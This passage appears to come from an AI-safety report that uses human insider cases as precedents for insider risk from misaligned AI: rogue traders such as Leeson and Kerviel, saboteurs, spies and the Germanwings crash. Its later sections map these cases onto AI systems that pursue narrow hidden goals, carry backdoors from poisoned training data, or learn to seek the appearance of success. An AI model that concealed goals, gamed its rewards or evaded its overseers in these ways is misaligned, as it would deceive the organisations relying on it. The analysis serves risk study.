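Prosecutors and Childs also disagreed about his motive. Prosecutors argued that he thought he would be safe from layoffs and outsourcing if only he had access. Childs said he was protecting the network from careless managers. He may have believed this, at least in part, since his supervisor regarded him as hard-working and thought he felt strongly responsible for the network. Someone can be devoted to the system he looks after and still do harm by refusing to let his employer control it.

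A grievance or fear about a job seems to explain most of the harm in all five sabotage cases. These motives were limited, and the damage was too, at least compared with the trading losses. The largest financial loss from sabotage, at Omega, was less than 1 per cent of what Iguchi lost.

### Loss of life

On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz was the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. When the captain left the cockpit, Lubitz locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

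The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, concluded in its final report the following year that Lubitz had planned the crash to kill himself. He had a serious mental illness and had hidden it from his employer, probably because he feared losing his licence to fly. The BEA also found that on the outward flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, Lubitz had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times. Nobody on board noticed these selections, which look like a rehearsal.

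The BEA identified a motive that concerned Lubitz's own life. It gave him no particular reason to want 149 other people dead, but he acted on it when their lives depended entirely on him. The captain tried to break down the cockpit door but couldn't get in, because airlines had strengthened these doors to keep hijackers out after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are a less certain case. That September and October, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him.

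The Justice Department argued in its 2010 summary of the investigation that Ivins's vaccine work was in trouble and that an anthrax attack would show how badly the country needed it. He was in charge of a flask of spores that the FBI identified as the source of the anthrax in the letters, and records showed that he worked alone in the laboratory late at night shortly before the letters were posted. He had also helped the FBI analyse samples from the attacks. If the department was right, Ivins used the vaccine programme's materials to kill people in the hope of saving the programme.

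No court ever tested this account, and the evidence was circumstantial. Other scientists had access to the flask, and the FBI had spent years pursuing a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, before clearing him. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee, which the FBI had asked to review its laboratory work, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the case against Ivins, so its finding weakens the FBI's conclusion without refuting it. This case is a weaker basis for an argument about insiders than the Germanwings crash, which is much better established.

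### Secrets

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. Pistillo and colleagues cite him as a human precedent for the insider risk from AI because his job gave him authorised access to highly classified material, including information about human sources. In 2003, the Justice Department's inspector general found that he had handed over thousands of pages of secret documents, some of them on American plans for nuclear war.

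He stopped spying in about 1981, resumed in 1985, stopped again in 1991 and resumed in 1999. During the gaps he still had to hide what he had already done. Money was at least a large part of his motive. He received about $600,000 in cash and diamonds, and he later told an official commission that he had only wanted to get a little money and get out.

In 1985 Hanssen gave the KGB the names of three of its officers who were working for the United States. The Soviet Union executed two of them and imprisoned the third. But Aldrich Ames, a Soviet spy in the CIA, had already betrayed the same men, so this might have happened without Hanssen. The rest of the harm is hard to quantify, since much of it consists of operations that failed or that nobody could attempt.

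The secrets that Abdul Qadeer Khan took spread much further. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands from 1972 to 1975 for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These machines can make fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for nuclear bombs. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at a Urenco plant translating technical documents on advanced centrifuge designs. India tested a nuclear device the same year, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help build a bomb. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, knowing the designs and which companies supplied the parts.

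Pakistan put Khan in charge of its enrichment programme, and the country tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then he was at the centre of a network that sold centrifuge technology to countries including Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network also supplied Libya with a warhead design.

Khan was therefore an insider twice, first at the Dutch firm and then in Pakistan's nuclear programme. Patriotism seems to explain the first betrayal fairly well, but it does not readily explain the sales. It is unclear whether he betrayed Pakistan at all. In 2004 he confessed on television to acting without the government's authority, but he withdrew the confession four years later, and many outside observers doubt that he could have exported such equipment without the military's help. The original theft was only one cause of what followed, since Pakistan had already decided to pursue a bomb and might have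 found another way to make one, though probably more slowly.

Even so, the case shows that an insider's theft can have effects well beyond the organisation involved, which sabotage at a single organisation cannot show. The designs Khan took from one company had effects in at least four countries over three decades. People who had never had access to Urenco could use the designs and pass them on.

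### Single acts and long-hidden conduct

Hanssen's espionage did harm in a similar way to rogue trading. Each delivery of documents added to the damage, and he could make another only while the earlier ones went undiscovered. If the FBI had caught him in 1981, he would never have given the KGB the three names.

Lubitz needed only a moment when he had full control and nobody else could intervene. He didn't have to falsify anything or maintain a deception afterwards. The Akhters also did all their damage to the databases within hours, before their employer could stop them. In such cases an organisation cannot count on discovering the harm while it is small, because it may be complete before anyone knows about it.

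The insider may still have something to hide before doing the damage. Lubitz hid his illness, and Lloyd hid several months of tests. But an intention is much easier to hide than a large loss. To hide his losses, Leeson needed false accounts, false explanations and a steady supply of cash, and any of these could have exposed him. Lloyd's tests left traces too, but investigators found them only when they investigated the damage.

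Some cases combine both patterns. Lu's sabotage lasted about a year and ended with a sudden lockout. Childs built up sole control over many months, and it began to harm the city almost as soon as his managers tried to take it away. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he mailed the letters within about three weeks but hid his guilt for nearly seven years.

The single acts suggest that great harm does not always require a sustained plan. Lubitz needed only the power his job already gave him. But the cases are weaker evidence that a motive present in only some situations can lead to such harm. Lubitz and Lloyd both prepared in advance, and they kept their intentions to themselves on days when they did nothing wrong. The Akhters are a closer example of such a motive, because their wish for revenge apparently began with the meeting where they lost their jobs, though they were not very trustworthy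 before it.

### Which harms could anyone undo?

| Insider | How long it lasted | How far others could undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Lloyd | At least five months of preparation, then one mass deletion | Specialists failed to recover the programs |
| Davis Lu | About a year, ending in a lockout | Probably most of it; the recorded loss is financial |
| Akhter brothers | Several hours | Only partly; some agencies reportedly lost records for good |
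| Vitek Boden | About three months | The clean-up took days, but faults stayed above normal until October |
| Terry Childs | More than a year of sole control, then a 12-day lockout | Almost entirely, apart from the money spent |
| Andreas Lubitz | About ten minutes | Not at all |
| Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right | Two sets of letters within about three weeks | Workers decontaminated the buildings; five people had died |
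| Robert Hanssen | About 21 years, with long gaps | The FBI could change its methods but could not recover the secrets |
| A. Q. Khan | About three years in the Netherlands, then decades in Pakistan | Libya gave up its programme in 2003; Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons |

In the attacks on computer systems, the outcome depended more on whether a copy or a key survived than on how much the insider destroyed or locked. Omega could not recover its programs because Lloyd had controlled the backups as well as the originals. San Francisco fared better because Childs had kept a copy of the network's settings and eventually chose to hand it over. The agencies whose databases the Akhters deleted had mixed results. The Record cites a Bloomberg report that some agencies permanently lost all the public records requests they received between 14 and 18 February 2025, and that another lost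 a month of them.

The harm from a leaked secret continues for as long as any copy survives in the wrong hands. Libya could give up the centrifuges it had bought from Khan's network, but people who had seen the designs would still remember them.

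## How often do insiders do great harm, and how great can it be?

The Barings, Omega Engineering and Germanwings cases show that a trusted person can do enormous harm, but they can't tell us how often it happens. Few people write about traders who hide a small loss for a week and then admit it, or about traders who never hide one. An estimate needs a count of the less dramatic cases and, ideally, of everyone who had similar access and did nothing wrong.

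### What researchers have counted

The largest body of evidence is about fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest in a series of studies by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, while Leeson lost more than 10,000 times that amount. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

Even this sample probably overstates the damage that fraudsters usually do. ACFE asked each examiner to describe only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Twenty-nine per cent of the examiners had investigated more than twenty frauds in two years, so the survey missed many smaller ones. ACFE also counts only people who misuse an employer's resources to enrich themselves, which excludes Lubitz and probably Childs.

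Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme have collected a wider range of cases, including sabotage and the theft of intellectual property. The university's Software Engineering Institute put the total at more than 700 by early 2012. Carnegie Mellon's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) draws on American cases with public records, mostly from federal criminal courts, and leaves out those that were dismissed or settled. It therefore misses saboteurs whose employers quietly sacked them. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Insider Threats* (2005) that an early CERT study described 49 attacks in detail but did not indicate how common such attacks were.

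Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), published a study of 120 insider cases in 2013. In the United States, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) analysed 209 people for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. It draws on published sources, so it can't include spies the government never exposed. It also includes some people most readers would not call spies, such as leakers and exporters of forbidden technology.

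Counts like these also depend on how willing a government is to prosecute. For example, the number of known American spies rose in the 1980s, perhaps partly because the Carter administration decided in 1977 to prosecute more of them.

All four collections list people who did something wrong and got caught. None includes the number of people who could have done the same.

### When insiders turn

Only 6 per cent of the incidents in CPNI's study involved deliberate infiltration, according to *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, a police science magazine's article on Paul Martin's work. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015), which draws on the same research, describes employees who meant no harm when they joined but whose loyalties changed later. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining.

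The American figures show who made the first approach, which is a slightly different question. Of the 67 people on Herbig's list who began in 1990 or later, 60 per cent volunteered and the rest were recruited, often by family or friends. Foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter of the 67.

These proportions may be too low for infiltrators and recruited agents, since people professionally trained in concealment are presumably harder to catch than angry employees. But if the British figure is roughly right, pre-employment checks cannot remove most of the risk, because most future insiders have nothing to hide when they are hired.

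*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of removing US defence resources. Most had been active for less than two years and nearly all for less than ten, which makes Hanssen's 21 years look exceptional.

### How rare are they?

Taylor and Snow estimated in a 1997 article that fewer than 0.001 per cent of people with access to classified information (one in 100,000) ever commit treason. The figure is hard to check, but it is compatible with Herbig's list. At that rate, her 209 offenders would imply a population of about 21 million, which seems plausible for everyone who had access to American secrets over nearly seventy years. Some of her offenders never held a security clearance, so the implied population is somewhat smaller.

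Lesser misconduct is much more common. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* cites a 2013 British survey in which 6 per cent of organisations reported at least one case of sabotage to their systems or data. Staff had deliberately caused 10 per cent of companies' worst security breaches. PwC's *Insider risk client survey insights 2026* found that one in three organisations had experienced an insider incident in the previous 12 months, although PwC surveyed its own clients, to whom it sells advice. Such surveys count incidents of any seriousness per organisation, so we cannot use them to calculate a rate of great harm per employee.

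The true rates are higher than the known ones, but it is unclear by how much. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment that sent employees three messages based on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each going further than the last. No more than 39 per cent of employees reported them. Companies also keep quiet about many of the incidents they discover, according to CRN's *Rogue Employees Are Good At Covering Their Tracks*. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations treat a lack of evidence about insiders as evidence that they have none, and that the best insiders may never be found.

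This bias probably affects small harms more than large ones. A firm may never notice that a few thousand dollars are missing, but Barings could not have overlooked £827 million for much longer than it did. The count of enormous financial losses is therefore probably fairly complete. But some very damaging spies may never have been discovered, because a spy who copies a document leaves the original in place.

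### Rare motives in a large workforce

Suppose that one employee in 10,000 does serious harm in any given year. No one has measured this rate, and it serves here only as an example. The chance that a particular employee does no serious harm is then 0.9999. If 100,000 employees behave independently of one another, the chance that none of them does is

0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

so the organisation has a 99.995 per cent chance of at least one case during the year. On average it will have ten.

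| Employees | Average cases a year, at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one, at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of at least one, at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Practically certain | 99.995% |

A manager in the organisation of 100,000 would have good reason to trust any individual employee, but would still have to plan for several betrayals a year. At the same rate, a firm with 50 staff would have its first case after 200 years on average.

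The British survey fits this pattern. In it, 31 per cent of large organisations reported misuse of confidential information, compared with 12 per cent of organisations with fewer than 50 staff. Large organisations may also be better at noticing misuse, which could explain part of the difference.

It is generous to assume that insiders act independently, because colleagues share managers, pay cuts and grievances, and some of them conspire. If cases cluster for these reasons, the average stays at ten a year, but years with very few cases and years with very many both become more likely. The assumption is much less realistic for copies of a single AI model, which may all fail in the same way at once.

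### A few cases account for most of the losses

The average loss in ACFE's cases was $1,457,000, 14 times the median. A gap like this is typical of a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are common enough to dominate the total. In a light-tailed distribution, such as human height, the largest of a thousand values adds almost nothing to the total, but the costliest of a thousand frauds may add a great deal.

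ACFE's published figures allow a rough calculation of how concentrated the losses are. A quarter of the frauds cost $22,000 or less, half cost $104,000 or less, and three quarters cost $600,000 or less. Suppose that every fraud in the cheapest three quarters had cost as much as these limits allow. Together they would have contributed only

($22,000 + $104,000 + $600,000) ÷ 4 = $181,500

to the average of $1,457,000, or about 12 per cent of it. The most expensive quarter must therefore account for at least 87 per cent of all the money lost. The real share is higher, because ACFE capped the largest 2.5 per cent of losses before it worked out the average.

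Losses at banks can be far larger. Kerviel lost €4.9 billion, worth about $7 billion at the time, which is roughly twice ACFE's capped total for all 2,402 cases. It was also nearly half the combined losses of Leeson, Iguchi, Hamanaka, Rusnak, Kerviel and Adoboli, whose cases are among the worst in the history of finance.

Statisticians often describe heavy tails with a *Pareto distribution*, in which the share of cases that cost more than some amount x is proportional to

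1/x^α.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 1, doubling the amount halves the share of cases above it. In ACFE's data, the share falls more slowly than that over at least part of the range. A quarter of the frauds cost more than $600,000. If α were 1, about 15 per cent would have cost more than $1 million, but 20 per cent did. The share must fall faster at larger amounts, because the money available to steal is limited.

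Heavy tails make large numbers of insiders more worrying. If α is 1, the worst of 1,000 cases will typically be about ten times as bad as the worst of 100. So we should expect the worst case to get worse as more people or systems gain access to valuable things, even if each of them is as trustworthy as before. A long run of modest losses also gives little assurance that the next loss will be modest.

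Some losses are very large partly because the fraud had longer to grow. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, an accounting firm's summary of the ACFE study, gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds discovered within six months and $1.12 million for the 5 per cent that lasted more than five years. But time can't be the whole explanation, because Kerviel built up his €50 billion position within weeks.

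### Why has no insider done worse?

No known insider has caused a global catastrophe. Martin estimates that trusted insiders have killed hundreds of people, and Lubitz's passengers and crew make up a large part of any such figure. Most of the financial losses did not destroy the firm. Someone who doubts that a partly misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe can reasonably point to this record. Billions of people have held jobs, many with grievances, debts or secrets, and the worst outcomes have been bankruptcies, a plane crash and some very damaging espionage.

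How reassuring this is depends on what limited the harm. Limited access is the explanation with the most evidence. In ACFE's cases, owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Groups of three or more fraudsters, who could combine their access, caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for those who acted alone. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, attributes the large number of fraudsters in accounting and operations to their broad access to assets and financial records. These findings don't prove that access alone explains the difference, since executives can also overrule people who ask questions. But harm does seem to grow with access, and very few jobs give one person access to anything of worldwide importance.

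The institutions around an insider can also absorb a good deal of damage. CRN quotes a forensic investigator who works for insurers as saying that a bank can often write off a rogue employee's losses or recover them through the courts. ACFE's examiners estimate that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud each year. ACFE applies this percentage to world output to reach a figure of more than $5.5 trillion, which is a crude extrapolation from professional opinion. If that figure is anywhere near right, though, the world economy survives trillions of dollars of insider fraud every year.

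The economy survives insider losses partly because they fall on millions of separate organisations at different times. Concentrated losses are harder to bear. ACFE found the highest median losses at organisations with fewer than 100 employees, which usually have the least money to cover them. Barings failed after a smaller loss than the one Société Générale survived. Capital and insurance also can't undo deaths or the theft of secrets.

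Motives may have mattered too, since very few people want to kill on a huge scale. Among Herbig's more recent offenders, money was a motive for 28 per cent and divided loyalties for 22 per cent. Someone who steals from an employer generally needs it to stay in business, and someone who spies for another country presumably wants that country to survive.

An insider is especially unlikely to cause a catastrophe when both the motive and the access are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would be willing to cause a global catastrophe, and that one in 100,000 has a job that would make it possible. If the two are unrelated, only one person in 10 billion would have both, and the world has about 8 billion people. If one person in 1,000 had such a job instead, about 80 people would have both, even though no more people were willing. On these assumptions, we could infer little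 from the good record so far about a world in which many more people, or AI systems, had that kind of access.

This arithmetic applies only to intended harm. The traders did not want to ruin their employers, but their losses were still large.

Luck is the least comfortable explanation, and the record is too short to rule it out. If the risk of an insider causing a global catastrophe had been 1 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would have been

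0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 45 per cent.

A clean record is therefore not very surprising even at that rate, which most people would consider intolerable. The record is strong evidence against a rate of 5 per cent a year, at which the chance of 80 clean years would have been less than 2 per cent. It is weaker evidence against the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to observe the failure.

The worst case so far is a poor guide to the worst case possible. Hamanaka's rogue trading loss, which came to light in the summer of 1996, was about twice the size of Leeson's, revealed the year before. Kerviel later lost more than twice as much as Hamanaka.

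Some past cases may also cause more harm in the future. Pakistan and North Korea both gained from Khan's theft of centrifuge designs, and neither has used a nuclear weapon in war. Whether they ever do depends on their governments, and safeguards at Khan's former employer can no longer affect that.

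## Was it the narrow motive that did the damage?

The argument from precedent relies on the claim that people like Leeson had a limited motive, behaved well apart from it, and did great harm because of it. A critic could reply that Leeson wanted more than to hide a loss, that by the end he was lying in most of what he did, or that Barings ruined itself by failing to supervise him. Each of these objections has some merit.

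### What the insiders wanted

Leeson has always maintained that he began deceiving Barings to hide losses and win them back. In an interview quoted by Treasury Today, he said that he did not expect his first deception to last more than two days, and that he grew confident when nobody found it. But Eddie George, then Governor of the Bank of England, called the scheme "premeditated" and said that Leeson had developed it with great care, according to Eisenhammer, Brown and Willcock in *Bank of England offloads blame for Barings collapse*.

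Leeson's explanation looks incomplete because, according to his memoir, he won back all his losses in July 1993 and later went back to account 88888. He also used the account to inflate his reported profits. He seems to have wanted to look like a successful trader, and hiding losses was part of that. This motive is broader than hiding one loss but still limited, since nothing suggests that he wanted to harm Barings or to run it.

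This limited aim required a great deal of dishonesty. Leeson had to bring the balance of account 88888 to zero whenever someone was due to look at it. At the end of September 1992 he did this by recording a payment from London a day before it arrived, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of a High Court judgment. He also lied to the auditors. The Singapore office earned some revenue from other business, and the judge took half of it into account when working out damages. But arbitrage, his main authorised job, had become a cover for his bets. He looked to his colleagues like someone who cooperated in almost everything, but that description fits what he was actually doing less well.

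Kerviel's motive is harder to identify. *Accounting for Greed* (Krawiec, 2000), a law journal article about why rogue trading persists, distinguishes two kinds of limit that banks set for traders. A risk limit restricts how much a trader may bet, and a loss limit restricts how much he may lose before someone steps in. Iguchi evaded only his loss limit, since he was trading ordinary government bonds, while Leeson evaded both. Kerviel was evading only his risk limit when he hid his gain at the end of 2007. He may have wanted recognition and the bonus that comes with it, but that is a guess. In finews.asia's *What Makes a Rogue Trader?*, Georges Gamma, who helped UBS investigate Adoboli, says that greed plays a role but that rogue traders typically are not trying to enrich themselves. Whatever Kerviel wanted, he had to keep entering false trades to hide his real ones.

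Tim Lloyd, the saboteur at Omega Engineering, fits the argument better than either trader. According to the prosecution, he prepared his revenge while doing work that earned him a good review. He needed far fewer lies than Leeson because he had no damage to explain until his code ran.

The motive seems to have made an enormous difference in the trading cases. Krawiec reports that Iguchi's fraud began with a loss of $50,000, and that Leeson's allegedly began with a clerk's error of about £20,000. If they had reported these losses, their employers would have lost roughly those amounts. Iguchi's final loss was 22,000 times as large as his first, and Leeson's was about 41,000 times as large. The starting figures may come partly from the traders' own accounts, which make the frauds sound more innocent. Honest traders can also lose a lot of money, but one who lost about $100 million a year would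 not have kept his job for eleven years, because his managers would have known.

### A small aim that was always active

A trader who hides his losses in every report and meeting has a narrow motive, but he acts on it in many situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives three reasons why a model might do serious harm inside a powerful organisation. It might pursue dangerous goals strategically and persistently, it might pursue them occasionally in some situations, or it might make an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. Leeson pursued his goal strategically and persistently, so under Anthropic's definitions his conduct is much closer to a coherent misaligned goal than to context-dependent misalignment, even though his goal was narrow.

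He also acquired resources, kept control of the records and misled the people who might have stopped him. People who worry about power-seeking AI expect this behavior from a system with much more ambitious goals. He needed to do these things to hide a growing loss and, as far as anyone knows, did not value any of them for their own sake.

Leeson had a sustained plan, so the collapse of Barings is consistent with the view that a catastrophe requires one. But his case counts against the view that only an agent with very large aims would make such a plan and hide it.

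Most of the spies and saboteurs resemble Leeson in this respect. Hanssen, Lubitz and Lloyd did harm rarely, or only once, but protected their secrets the rest of the time. The corresponding AI system would have a coherent goal and few opportunities to act on it.

Motives that begin suddenly look more like context-dependent ones. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure, in which 92 per cent of attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. But a motive that starts late can still be permanent. Beant Singh, a long-standing bodyguard and personal favourite of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, presumably had no wish to kill her before June 1984, when she sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. He then conspired with another Sikh guard,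 and they assassinated her that October. The sabotage study also found that 97 per cent of the attackers had worried a supervisor or colleague before they struck, which suggests that few behaved quite normally until the last moment.

The best human match for context-dependent misalignment may be a bank robbery that Bunn and Sagan describe. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to act together to open the vault. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both men to help. Prosecutors later charged one of them with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. On any other day the managers would presumably have tried to prevent a robbery, and they had no plan to hide. They did harm only in one situation, which other people had created. Their motive, protecting their families, was always there, but it became harmful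 only when someone exploited it.

Anthropic has a similar concern about models. According to NDTV, it expects narrowly targeted bad behaviour, such as a backdoor planted by poisoning training data, to be especially hard to catch.

| How the motive behaved | Human cases | Closest kind of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Active and protected almost every day | Leeson, Iguchi, Hamanaka, Rusnak, Kerviel, Adoboli | Coherent, with a narrow object |
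| Acted on rarely, but hidden in between | Hanssen, Lloyd, Lubitz; Ivins, if the FBI was right | Coherent, with few opportunities |
| Began after a particular event, then lasted | Gandhi's guards, Lu, Boden | Coherent from that point on |
| Harmful only in one situation | The Northern Bank managers; perhaps the Akhter brothers' deletions | Context-dependent |

The last row is short, and its cases are weak. The Akhters were misusing their access before anyone fired them, and the Northern Bank lost about 3 per cent of what Leeson lost. None of the worst human cases clearly involves a harmful drive that was absent most of the time. The worst cases are good evidence that a small aim can lead to great harm when someone pursues it persistently, but very little evidence about an aim that comes and goes.

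### Who was to blame for Barings?

The British and Singaporean investigators agreed that Leeson's unauthorised trading caused the losses and that Barings should have stopped it, but they disagreed about his superiors.

The Board of Banking Supervision attributed the collapse to the activities of apparently one person, which went undetected because of "a failure of management and other internal controls of the most basic kind". The Reserve Bank of Australia summarises the finding as a "virtual total failure" of risk management and control. The finding is severe, but it portrays the managers mainly as people who were deceived and did their jobs badly.

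MPs from both main parties thought this excused too many people, and called Leeson a scapegoat. Some peers in effect agreed. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1995), the Labour peer Lord Eatwell read the report as naming three necessary causes: Leeson's trading, a total failure of management, and a serious failure by the Bank of England as regulator. He spoke of "a rogue management and a rogue regulatory system". But Eatwell was arguing for a wider review of banking supervision, and the Board itself did not hold the Bank of England responsible for the collapse.

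The Singapore inspectors, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, went much further in their report of October 1995. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reports that the auditors Coopers & Lybrand had found a £50 million discrepancy in the Singapore accounts that January. The inspectors' main accusation was that Peter Norris, the chief executive of Barings' investment bank, and James Bax, its regional manager in South-east Asia, played this down and discouraged an independent investigation. Both men denied it, and the inspectors did not believe them.

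Barings' managers said they had never known about account 88888. The inspectors replied that the managers could have stayed ignorant only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth", and noted that Barings found the account within hours of Leeson's disappearance. Norris denied that he and Leeson had discussed Leeson's positions in Singapore that February, but the inspectors had independent witnesses who contradicted him, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*.

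Even if the inspectors were right about the cover-up, it began too late to explain most of the fraud's history. But it could help explain the size of the disaster, since most of the final loss came after the cover-up began.

Leeson may not have been the only person at Barings with a narrow motive for keeping quiet. The inspectors conjectured that Norris, who had taken over Barings' securities business after it lost £11 million under his predecessor, would not have wanted a larger failure to come out. Norris and Bax each later received a four-year ban from serving as a company director. The Taipei Times (2005) quotes the grounds in Bax's case as "very serious failures of management", which suggests incompetence more than conspiracy.

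In 2003 a High Court judge ruled on a claim by Barings' Singapore subsidiary against its former auditors, Deloitte & Touche. He found that the auditors had been negligent in 1992 and 1993, but he reduced the damages because the company was also at fault. The reduction was 50 per cent for losses up to mid-August 1993, 60 per cent for the rest of that year and 80 per cent for the first four months of 1994. He did not hold the auditors responsible for any losses after April 1994, because Barings in London was by then funding the fraud and should have investigated it. The subsidiary had claimed more than £1 billion, but according to 7KBW's *Barings -v- Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a page by barristers who defended Deloitte, it won just over £1.5 million.

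The 80 per cent includes Leeson's own fault as well as the managers'. The judge counted Leeson's fault as the company's because he was its employee. The official investigators treated Leeson's control of both trading and settlement as a basic failure, but the judge said this was usual for small brokers in Singapore and added very little to the risk.

A court needs percentages to award damages, but they are a poor guide to what caused the collapse. A loss anywhere near £827 million required both Leeson's dishonesty and careless managers in London who didn't check his requests for money.

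### Did the banks encourage it?

Krawiec has a less flattering explanation of why managers fail to stop rogue traders: they have consciously decided to tolerate some rogue trading, because the conditions that produce rogue traders also produce profitable ones. She is trying to explain why rogue trading continues even though banks spend millions on monitoring their traders and a rogue trader can destroy the bank and his managers' jobs with it. Most commentators instead blame faulty controls and expect banks to learn from each scandal.

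Traders typically receive 10 to 12 per cent of their net profits as a bonus, so they share in the gains from a large bet and bear little of the loss. Their managers' pay and status also rise when the bets succeed. A trader who does very well gets less supervision, which makes it easier to take the risks that keep him among the top performers. Written rules forbid him to exceed his limits, but Krawiec thinks he learns more from what the bank pays him for. She identifies greed, risk-taking and independence as three informal norms that banks foster on trading floors.

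Firms can lose valuable staff when they change these norms. After large trading losses in 1994, the investment bank Salomon Brothers began paying its staff up to half of their earnings in shares that they could not sell for five years. It lost 20 of its 200 managing directors, including several top traders, and later dropped the plan.

This argument works well for risk limits, since a bank can profit when a trader exceeds them. It works less well for hidden losses, from which the bank gains nothing. Krawiec recognises this difficulty and turns to psychology. In experiments by B. M. Staw, people gave more money to a failing corporate division if they had made the original decision to fund it. Other studies found that people rate an employee more highly if they helped hire him. On this view, the managers who had promoted Leeson were reluctant to see that they had misjudged him, and Leeson himself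 said that "they wanted to believe".

The evidence for a conscious decision is thin. Krawiec calls her ideas "very preliminary" and says someone should test them. The public hears only about unauthorised bets that fail, so nobody knows how often banks have quietly profited from ones that succeed. Incompetence could also explain much of what happened at Barings, where senior managers do not seem to have understood how margin worked.

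Kerviel's case suits her theory better, because his hidden bets were making money for a time. In a later article, *The Return of the Rogue*, Krawiec argues that Société Générale and other banks chose to ignore many warning signs in pursuit of higher profits. A French appeal court also gave weight to the bank's failings when, in 2016, it cut the damages Kerviel owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million.

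If Krawiec is even partly right, the rogue trader wanted to report high profits because the bank rewarded him for it. That makes him a closer parallel to an AI system that has learned to seek the appearance of success because its training rewarded that appearance. Redwood Research suspects that current models have learned to do this.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Institutions can fail just as badly when nobody profits from the failure. In their guide for managers of nuclear sites, which takes most of its examples from elsewhere, Bunn and Sagan warn against assuming that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. They also warn against the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that a well-liked employee must be trustworthy. When officials suggested moving Indira Gandhi's Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound, she refused because moving them would have damaged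 her reputation for treating all communities equally.

The most detailed example is Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had told colleagues and supervisors that suicide bombing was justified, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army was short of psychiatrists, and his colleagues knew he would soon move to another base. Investigators in San Diego had found emails between Hasan and a terrorist abroad, but they and their colleagues in Washington each thought the other office was monitoring him.

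Hasan had not hidden his views, so the failure to stop him can hardly be blamed on deception. Bunn and Sagan also describe insiders whom a loyalty test would miss. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system of Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that it needed better security, hoping to be rewarded for his diligence.

A collection of failures can't show how often organisations act on warnings, or how many employees who cause concern never do harm. Warnings also look much clearer in hindsight. But the examples make it hard to dismiss Barings as one badly run bank.

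### Does shared blame weaken the precedent?

Defenders of the precedent can accept that institutions share the blame. AI systems will also work for organisations that ignore warnings, reward good results without asking how they came about, and put off awkward decisions. If a narrow motive does great harm only in a flawed institution, and flawed institutions are common, then narrow motives are still dangerous.

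This is a good answer to the claim that Leeson's motive doesn't matter because management was the real cause at Barings, but it depends on how common such serious flaws are. The controls at Barings failed almost completely. The other five firms with famous rogue traders also had weak controls but survived, so a typical organisation would probably lose less than Barings did. But high stakes do not guarantee good controls. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, which the guards ignored because they were used to false ones. The protesters were outsiders, but an insider would have known that the guards ignored alarms.

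Some of the failures also happened because the insider was a human being. Hasan's colleagues wanted to avoid a difficult procedure, and some were afraid of appearing to discriminate against a Muslim. An organisation might find it easier to switch off an AI agent than to discipline an officer. The incentives Krawiec describes seem more likely to carry over to AI, since a manager whose bonus depends on reported profits has the same reason not to question those profits when software produces them.

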